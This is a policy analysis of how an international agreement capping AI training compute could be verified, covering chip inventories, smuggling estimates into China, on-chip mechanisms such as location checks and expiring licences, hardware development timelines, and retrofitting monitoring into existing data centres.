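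Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a stated size. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set it at 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human* both chose 10²⁷. If the minimum dangerous compute is 10²⁷ FLOP today, the choice determines how long it will be before a developer could build a dangerous system without exceeding the limit:

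| Ban above | H100s needed for 100 days | Time left at 3× a year | Time left at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | None | None |

The two proposals with the highest limit also require a licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. One of them, *A Narrow Path*, also bans any cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s).

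Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They also note that some 2025 models close to the frontier were trained with only a little more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Their agreement would therefore forbid training that several companies have already done. It would also require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP, an amount three H100s could perform in 100 days.

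A low limit delays a dangerous system only at sites that inspectors know about. A hidden project can ignore the limit, and 290 H100s are far too few for inspectors to find reliably. Such a violation would be harmless at first, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could not yet produce a dangerous system. It becomes dangerous when the minimum dangerous compute falls to what the cheater's hidden chips can supply. For the 5,000 hidden H100s in the earlier example, running for a year, that would happen after about two and a half years if the requirement falls 3× a year, or 14 months if it falls 10× a year, regardless of the threshold the negotiators had picked.

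Governments could try to slow the fall in the compute needed. Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain development for more than a few months, and suggests checking compliance by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly. It helps that the number of people who can advance the leading models is still fairly small. If AI systems take over the research, restrictions on people will be much less effective.

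### Do the savings reach small projects?

The calculations so far assume that better software helps a small training run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this. Their experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the trend gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

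Most of that gain comes from two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, and both help more at larger scales. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a 2,700-fold gain over 2012–2023 to changes that help more at larger scales, and only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year, to everything else. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers who compare new models with a very old design can mistake the growing advantage of one good idea for a steady supply of new ones. If compute had stopped growing, the improvement would have looked much smaller.

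This is mildly good news for verification. A cheater who shrinks a training run loses part of the advantage of modern methods, so each further cut is harder than the last. A cap on training would also stop the growth in compute that produced much of the measured progress.

There are several reasons not to rely on this result. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for 10²³ extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The project also did not test improvements in data or the later stages of training. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although both were trained with the same amount of compute, which suggests an improvement of 2× to 5× a year with no increase in scale.

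A cap could also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they kept getting more compute. With a fixed amount, they might try to get more from small runs, as academic groups already do. Progress at small scales could then be faster than the historical record implies. The dates for 1,000 chips are therefore less certain than those for 10,000, and could be too early or too late.

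### Matching the leaders or reaching a fixed level

A secret project that wants to keep up with legal developers needs more compute each year. Better algorithms don't help it keep up, because legal developers can use them too. It has to match their compute, and the compute used for the largest language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. If the leaders used 290,000 H100s today and continued at that rate, the secret project would need 36 million after three years, which is more than Nvidia's output for 2026. If software improved 3× a year, a project that only wanted to match what 290,000 H100s can achieve today would need about 10,000 by then.

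If training is capped, the compute needed to match the leading developers stops rising. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a secret project could match them in any year by running 2,900 H100s for 100 days. With 29,000 H100s, it could use ten times as much compute as any legal developer. The legal systems would be less dangerous than if today's trend continued, but a cheater could overtake them with far fewer chips than it would need without the cap. Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would instead let the permitted level of ability rise gradually. That would make it harder for a project with a fixed stock of hidden chips to keep up with legal developers, but it would not stop the project from eventually reaching any fixed level of danger.

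## Can the world's AI chips still be counted?

Governments that worked together could probably still find nearly all of the world's AI chips, but they may miss several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Researchers can name the owners of almost four-fifths of the AI compute sold up to the end of 2025 using only public information. Governments would get much further because they could order companies to open their records. A secret project would start with whatever chips governments failed to find, and the number of those chips probably grows every year that new chips go unregistered.

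### How a baseline inventory would work

Inspectors would begin with production records, because nobody can hide more chips than the factories have made. Packaging plants have records of how many chips of each model they have finished, but outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data describes dividing Nvidia's revenue by the estimated price of each model, then comparing the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped seven million chips of its Hopper and Blackwell generations (which include the H100 and B200, respectively) by October 2025. For the chips Google designs for itself, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Factory records would remove most of this uncertainty, but they do not show where the chips went.

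A chipmaker's sales records show the first buyer, who often isn't the final one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data explains that Nvidia delivers many of its chips to companies that build them into servers and sell the servers. Inspectors would also need records from server makers, distributors and resellers, and a smuggler could hide chips if just one of these companies falsified its records.

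Next, owners would declare how many chips they have and where. Inspectors can check a declaration against other facts about the company. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors that in 2024 its chip count grew from 53,000 to 250,000 and its power capacity from 70 megawatts to 360. That is 1,472 watts per added chip, close to the 1,454 watts Epoch AI separately calculated for an H100 with its share of the server and network. If CoreWeave had left out 50,000 of the new chips, the figure would have been nearly 2,000 watts, far above Epoch AI's estimate.

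A dishonest owner can understate both numbers or leave out a whole site. Baker found that early nuclear inspections had the same weakness. Inspectors of AI chips could at least compare the declarations with a total from the factories.

Site counts come last, with inspectors visiting each declared data centre to count the chips and read their serial numbers. They would also have to visit warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes three months to enter use. The other four million would have been in transit or awaiting installation at a data centre. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory, which is not included in the 20 million. The parties would need to pick one date for the whole count and restrict shipments around it, or some chips would be counted twice and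 others missed.

Inspectors can then reconcile the totals:

unexplained = made − installed − in storage or transit − destroyed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how this works on a small scale. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000, equal in computing power to about 111,000 H100s, may have gone to China. Subtraction shows that chips are missing, but someone still has to find them. The calculation also has to allow for scrapped chips, and a cheater could claim to have scrapped chips that still work. Inspectors would have to see the remains or count every such chip as missing.

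### What the public data show

Epoch AI has built the most detailed public account of who owns AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* uses it to show that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners. The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because they match Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents and its estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. The 15.7 million also equals the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for seven American companies:

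| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71.0% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.2% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.7% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 16.6% |

Most of these numbers come from company accounts. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. The exceptions are xAI and CoreWeave, whose numbers it estimates mainly from data-centre capacity.

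The "everyone else" row includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, national laboratories and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could probably trace much of this too, which would leave on the order of a million H100-equivalents with no known owner.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the 20.2 million, partly because it includes only sites big and visible enough to confirm from public sources. The ownership data don't even give the country, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes, and American companies often build abroad. Newer estimates from customs records, listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in October 2026, put 72% of the compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips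 China makes itself.

The data also have errors and gaps large enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that until April 2026 the total was about a million H100-equivalents too high, because Oracle's chips were counted both under Oracle and under "Other". The data cover five chip suppliers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. IDC's count for 2025 includes about 840,000 accelerator cards from other Chinese companies. Even if each card was equal to only a quarter of an H100, the table would be missing about 210,000 H100-equivalents.

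The breakdown by owner stops at the end of 2025, and the world's stock has since grown to probably around 50 million H100-equivalents. The compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5× a year. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects 23 million from Nvidia for the whole year. Ownership may also be getting harder to follow, because Broadcom planned to start selling Google's chips to outside customers such as Anthropic.

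### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smuggling into China is the best available evidence of how many chips can go untracked. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which has led to a busy black market. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

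One method counts chips as they leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that comes from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI then lowers the total, since some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected cases. Its median guess, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to well over half. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

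The other method starts from the sellers inside China. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and multiplies them by annual sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, it estimates a total of 700,000 chips.

The agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance because both ranges are very wide and several cases appear on both lists. Other published estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the resale market from that work. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. The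 lower end of Epoch AI's range seems fairly solid because it is close to the total of the publicly alleged cases. The upper end depends mostly on the guess about detection.

These chips got through because enforcement was weak. The budget of the US agency that enforces export controls was shrinking in real terms, and CNAS calculates that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice what the agency spends on enforcement in a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot enforce even its existing rules without something like a requirement for sellers to check who their customers are. An agreement that put inspectors in the packaging plants should keep track of new chips much better.

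The chips already in China would be harder to recover. They are hidden from the US government, but reselling them is legal in China, so the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted to declare them. If it wanted a secret project instead, it could start with chips that appear in no Chinese import records and that the United States has never managed to count.

### Where does Plan A's 98.5% come from?

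The Plan A team estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that most chips are in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide, and that investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The calculation is in one of the plan's supplements. Scher and colleagues would use more methods, including compulsory reporting, intelligence work, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice, but they do not estimate what percentage of chips these would locate.

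The public data allow a rough test of the 98.5% figure. Accounting for 98.5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents would leave about 300,000 missing. If the seven American companies in the table and all the Chinese buyers declared every chip they owned, investigators would still have to find 91% of the 3.36 million that belong to everyone else. That sounds achievable for ordinary cloud companies and laboratories, which have no reason to hide anything.

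However, the 3.36 million probably include the smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks most of them left through server makers and small cloud companies, so they would still appear in its figures as sales to "other" owners. If its median estimate of 660,000 is right, investigators who found every other chip in the world would still have to find more than half of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%. They might manage that with China's help. Without it, 98.5% looks optimistic, and 97% seems a more reasonable guess if China obstructs the search.

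Alexander applies the 1.5% to the world's chips in one passage and to China's in another. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, so 1.5% would be only 27,000. The missing 1.5% worldwide would be 300,000, enough for the 10²⁷ FLOP run in the earlier example. But no single cheater would control all of them, because some would belong to bankrupt start-ups or sit forgotten in storage.

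A secret stock of 300,000 H100-equivalents would be a sixth of China's AI compute but only about 2% of the United States', a difference that a worldwide percentage doesn't show. Chinese inspectors checking the United States would therefore need a much more exact count than American inspectors checking China, although American companies publish more about what they own.

The stock is not physically very big. A recent Blackwell chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so 300,000 H100-equivalents could be 120,000 chips, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's standard racks of 72. An inventory should list each chip's serial number and model, and be converted to H100-equivalents afterwards, because an inspector who only counted chips could miss a swap of new ones for old.

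### What does waiting cost?

If investigators can always find 98.5% of the chips, the number they miss grows as fast as the stock. The table assumes that the stock keeps growing 2.5× a year, in line with recent sales. The last column tracks a secret hoard of 300,000 H100-equivalents that started in 2025 and never gets new chips.

| End of | World stock, H100-equivalents | 1.5% of the stock | The 2025 hoard as a share of the stock |
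|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 300,000 | 1.5% |
| 2026 | 50 million | 760,000 | 0.6% |
| 2027 | 126 million | 1.9 million | 0.24% |
| 2028 | 316 million | 4.7 million | 0.1% |

The missing share may change, though. The five biggest American owners, whose chips are the easiest to trace, increased their share of the world's compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. If that continued, the missing share would shrink. But Nvidia reported that its other customers led its growth in the last quarter of that period. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling also grew, from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

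Waiting also gives old chips more time to change hands. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds that AI chips have stayed in use for training the leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, which IFP expected to remain useful for such training throughout 2026. After that, the big companies may start to sell them. Millions of chips would then pass to owners who keep worse records, some of whom would go out of business or resell the chips. Strong demand could postpone this. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire no chips in 2026, but that it scrapped about half of its much smaller 2022 fleet within a year.

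Lost records are a limited problem because old chips make up a small share of the total. Epoch AI notes that even if chips lasted forever, the last two years of sales would make up most of the stock. With growth of 2.5× a year, they would make up 84%. An inventory at the end of 2027 would mostly cover chips whose sellers still had the invoices.

Hidden chips also wear out, and a secret project could not easily replace them once inspectors tracked all new production. Reliable figures for how fast they fail are hard to find, and the rate would depend on how hard the project ran them. If 10% failed every year, a hoard of 300,000 would fall to about 177,000 after five years. Better software would more than make up for this loss. If it improved 3× a year, the chips still working after one year could do the work of 2.7 times the original number.

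A cheater with the 2025 hoard would fall far behind developers who keep buying new chips, as the last column of the table shows. The hoard is therefore harmless only if the danger comes from being ahead of other developers rather than from reaching a fixed level of ability.

Waiting therefore does the most harm by letting future chips go unregistered. At the present rate, factories produce about one and a half times as much AI compute in a year as they did in all previous years together. If governments registered every new chip from the packaging plant onwards, without searching for any old ones, the register would cover 60% of the world's AI compute after one year and 84% after two. The chips already missing would stay missing, but their number would not grow.

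## How long does it take to build verification into new chips?

A new security feature takes roughly two to three years to get from a finished specification to the first working data centres, and several more years to reach most of the world's AI compute. On chips that already contain security hardware, software can provide part of the verification within months, and Nvidia released such software in May 2026. But software can't protect a chip from a government willing to take it apart, and most of the long timelines in the closing-window argument come from the need to resist that kind of tampering.

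### From specification to installed chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chip development into 13 stages. Planners decide what the chip is for and set targets for speed, size and power. Architects lay out its main blocks. Engineers then describe each block's behaviour in register transfer level (RTL) code and test it in simulation. This testing can take up to 70% of the total effort. The team then freezes the RTL, converts it into a layout of transistors and wires, and sends the layout to the fab (tape-out). The fab takes three to four months to make the first wafers. Engineers test the chips that come back, and the first version rarely goes into production. Each revision adds months and requires a new set of masks (the stencils used in lithography), which costs tens of millions of dollars.

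Designers can normally add a security feature only until the RTL freeze. After that, Wong and colleagues assume only bug fixes, each of which must pass a formal review and more testing. A company could reopen the design, but in this market even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars. Engineers can still change the firmware, even after the chip is sold, but firmware can only use circuits already on the chip.

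Published durations vary, partly because they start and end at different stages of development. Getting from RTL to the first tests of a finished chip takes about 18 months, according to *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 to 24 months for designing a custom chip from scratch. Design & Reuse's *How Chip Startups Are Changing the Way Chips Are Designed* (2025) puts the industry's usual development cycle at 24 to 36 months. The longest figure, three to four years for a large AI chip, comes from *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips*, in which Synopsys, which sells chip design software, advertises how much faster one customer was.

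The fastest recent example is Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reports that it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with some help from OpenAI's own models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months, because they start when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024. Tape-out would then have been in late 2025, and OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026. On that schedule, even this unusually fast project takes about two and a half years from the first hires to the first use, including about a year after tape-out. AI can shorten the design work, but manufacturing the wafers still takes time.

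Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and building a data centre for them takes one to two years, although buyers can do both while the chip is still in development. A feature whose specification is finished today would probably reach its first data centres around 2029. Nvidia introduces a new architecture every one to two years, so a feature that missed the freeze would have to wait that long for the next one.

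Designers might save time by reusing a security block. Only 20–30% of the RTL in a typical modern chip is custom work, and the rest is blocks that the company licenses or has used before. Designers could add a security block the same way, but somebody would have to finish and test it before the chip's design was too far along.

### What could an on-chip mechanism prove?

The simplest mechanism checks where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the system would need several dozen servers and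 cost less than a million dollars over several years.

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists this check among the methods the United States could introduce in about a year. The check is of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The main security problem, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that someone might extract the private key. Another computer near the server could then respond in place of a chip that was in another country. Under an agreement, location checks could show that registered chips had stayed at their declared sites between inspections, but they would not show what the chips were computing or detect unregistered chips.

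A second mechanism, remote attestation, has the chip sign a report about itself. An H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and checks at start-up that its firmware is genuine. It can then sign a statement about its configuration that an outsider can verify. In principle, similar reports could cover the workload, such as how much compute a training run used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. The necessary security features are already common, but for this use they would have to be unusually secure, and governments might have to replace chips that fell short.

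Workload reports are much less developed than reports on a single chip's firmware. Ansari notes that the H100's protected mode doesn't cover work shared between several chips, whereas large training runs use thousands. Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would cover shared work, so its newest chips may not have this limit. Inspectors would also need a way to combine thousands of signed reports into a reliable account of one training run.

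A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. If inspectors could trust the counts from every chip at a site, the total would give an upper limit on the size of any training run there. That limit would be of little use at a large company, because 100,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, and the count is the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Counters would be more informative at small sites or in combination with workload reports. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest option against a cheater, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

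Expiring licences go further and stop a chip from working normally unless it regularly receives a new signed permission. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks would each control a circuit that the chip needs, and each would allow a limited amount of computing before requiring a new licence. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use about 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. A milder scheme from the research organisation RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed.

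Licences would be particularly useful against chips that owners hide after buying them, because a hidden chip would become nearly useless once its licence expired. A location check could only show that the chip was missing. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down another country's data centres. One solution is to require approval from several governments, though Ansari rates this as speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

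The most ambitious proposal would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) called this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, and Petrie and colleagues developed the idea further in 2025. The second processor could count operations, record fingerprints of the training data and, by accounting for all the compute, help prove that a developer had not done something. If anyone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The parties could change its rules through firmware updates, and an open-source design would let both sides look for hidden flaws.

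Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they expect that high physical security "could take several years". How much the processor would slow down the AI chip is also unknown. The processor can be a separate chip, so it doesn't have to wait for a new AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests one to two years for development and another year for mass production and installation. However, work seems to have stalled. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but that none were active by early 2026.

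The table compares Ansari's ratings with what each mechanism could do on chips that already have security hardware. "Near-term" means the remaining work is engineering, and "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Possible on existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term in software | Yes, if the key stays secret |
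| Signed reports of workload | Requires R&D | Reports on identity and firmware |
| Operation counters | Requires R&D | Counts that a cheater might falsify |
| Expiring licences | Near-term in a basic form, requires R&D to resist states | An early version in firmware |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Only by adding a device |

### Where the estimate of six to eight years comes from

Ansari's timeline relies on *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms and, according to Ansari, that the mechanisms would take another four years to spread. Work begun in December 2026 would therefore end between mid-2032 and late 2034. The almost three years since the estimate can't simply be subtracted, because it assumed that chip companies would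 lead the work on tamper protection, and they have not.

Development time depends on how hard the chip's owner will try to defeat the mechanism. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates, then making chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open them leaves marks, and eventually making them tamper-proof. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that the same CNAS study allowed months for the firmware stage but four to eight years for tamper-proofing. If tamper-proof chips then took four more years to spread, they would be widespread between late 2034 and late 2038. Ansari argues that tamper-evident chips are the right standard for a treaty, since international nuclear inspectors also aim to detect tampering rather than make it impossible.

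The 18 months to 4 years for development is about the length of an ordinary chip project, so extra money probably wouldn't shorten it much. The four years for the feature to spread are more flexible. If every new chip had the feature, these chips would make up 97% of the world's AI compute after four years at the present growth rate. In practice the feature would spread more slowly, because companies keep selling and using older designs, as they did with Hopper chips after Blackwell came out.

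Growth may also slow. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about a year to the time companies need to expand further. An agreement that limited AI development would probably also reduce demand for new chips. With growth of only 1.5× a year, chips with the feature would take four years to reach 80% of the total. Signing an agreement early could therefore delay the hardware needed to verify it, unless governments also had old chips replaced.

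### What has Nvidia shipped?

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced it was developing optional software for monitoring large numbers of its chips. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available five months later, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). NVIDIA describes it as a free service that runs a small program on each server. The program collects signed evidence of each chip's firmware and configuration, which NVIDIA checks daily or on request. These signed checks work only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. Hopper chips get ordinary monitoring, even though one of them, the H100, has hardware for signed reports. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that NVIDIA was considering location support for Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

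Nvidia first promoted the software as a way to keep data centres running well, but it has since become part of the company's response to smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed into US government audits. So far it covers more than 100,000 chips, about 2% of the number Nvidia was expected to ship in 2026 alone.

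Nvidia has been less open about what a legal requirement could achieve. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a US congressman who cosponsors a chip-tracking bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could implement the bill's safeguards. In March, Nvidia's industry association had called the same mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." A basic version is clearly feasible, since Nvidia now offers location checks to customers. It is much less clear whether it would work against a determined smuggler, and Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

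Other companies already sell or use similar technology. CNAS notes that Google remotely checks whether the chips in its data centres have been compromised, and that AMD, Apple and Intel also build in many of the necessary features. Intel has sold processors with functions that customers pay to unlock, which is technically similar to a licence. However, companies usually design these features assuming that no skilled attacker has physical access to the chip, and under an agreement the chip's owner might be such an attacker.

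Fleet Intelligence also depends on Nvidia to check the reports, which the Chinese government is unlikely to accept. China's main cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any (The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). The software also doesn't cover Huawei's chips. Huawei would have to add its own security hardware to those, on its own design schedule.

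### Which deadlines depend on new silicon?

Governments can check the identity and approximate location of recent Nvidia chips without waiting for new chip designs. They could require owners to register the chips and run verification software within about a year. Firmware could also provide rough operation counts and an early form of licensing. The delay comes from laws, company policy and enrolment rather than chip design, but these measures are still urgent if chips are going missing in the meantime.

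Mechanisms that must survive physical attack by a state need new hardware. A firmware update can't add a sealed enclosure or stop a well-equipped laboratory from reading a key out of a poorly protected circuit. How much of this protection an agreement needs depends on whether the parties let inspectors in. If they do, tamper-evident chips may be enough, and CNAS estimates that these could be widespread by 2032–2034. If they don't, the chips would have to be tamper-proof, which would take until 2034–2038. Agreeing to inspections could therefore save a few years of hardware development.

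Each RTL freeze is a deadline for features that need silicon. A company that misses one will keep making chips without the feature until its next architecture, and those chips will remain in use for years. But negotiators don't have to agree on the rules before the freeze. As CNAS points out, companies can build in the security features first and leave them unused. Companies could put a flexible security block in the next design, then use firmware to set the rules once there was an agreement.

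Nobody has yet finished a verification block that is known to withstand attack by a state's laboratories. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists this as an open problem, along with protecting the owner's secrets and making one mechanism work across different chips and networks. This research doesn't require a treaty, and it has to come before an ordinary chip project, which takes two or three years. If the research took two years, the first chips with such a block would reach data centres around 2031. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on software, inspectors and devices outside the chip.

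## Can chips already in use be verified?

Inspectors could probably verify how known AI chips are used by adding monitoring equipment to the data centres that house them, but engineers have so far tried only parts of such a system, on a few servers. The alternative is to wait until new chips with built-in verification features outnumber the old ones. That could take only a few years, but the old chips would still be running unmonitored.

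### How quickly would new chips outnumber old ones?

Suppose that from some date every new chip has a verification feature, and that the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor g each year. If owners retire no chips, legacy chips make up 1/gᵗ of the stock after t years:

| Growth of the stock per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (a slowdown) | 67% | 44% | 30% |
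| 2.25× | 44% | 20% | 9% |
| 2.5× (the recent rate) | 40% | 16% | 6% |

Legacy chips' share of the total falls quickly, but their number doesn't fall until owners retire them. By 2029, when a feature specified today would reach its first data centres, the stock could contain about 316 million H100-equivalents, all without the feature. Three years later, these would be only 6% of the total but could still carry out a thousand training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at the same time. If they stay useful for four years, the newest would matter until about late 2032.

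### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six kinds of evidence, or layers, for checking projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Only one of them depends on features inside the chip:

| Layer | Evidence | Works with legacy chips? |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Records that the chip keeps of its own activity | Only if the chip is secure enough |
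| Network taps | Data passing between machines | Yes, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors' questions to staff | Yes |
| Intelligence agencies | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes |

The layers are largely independent, and each could in principle reveal a violation alone, so a cheater would have to defeat them all. The three that rely on people need the least preparation. How well these three work depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. Taps and sensors could provide more exact evidence, but the paper concludes that cheaters will probably be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress on a list of engineering problems.

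### How a retrofit would work

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft hosted by MIRI, describes how inspectors could monitor existing chips with equipment built mostly from parts already on sale. The design has to satisfy two sides that distrust each other. The inspectors want proof of what the data centre's operator did with the chips, while the operator wants to keep its models, data and customers' conversations secret. It works as follows:

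1. Engineers divide the data centre into units of perhaps a few hundred chips. Everything that enters or leaves a unit must pass through a monitored connection.
2. A network tap on that connection copies the traffic and calculates hashes of it. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change at all, but doesn't reveal the data. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator gets the same hashes and checks that the tap has sent nothing else.
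3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a log of what each part of it was, such as a user's question and the model's answer.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching data into an isolated auditing system inside the data centre. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the operator fails the check.
5. The auditing system repeats the original computation and compares the result with the recorded one. It also checks whether the computation followed the rules, for example by using an approved model.
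6. The inspectors receive a short verdict and none of the underlying data.

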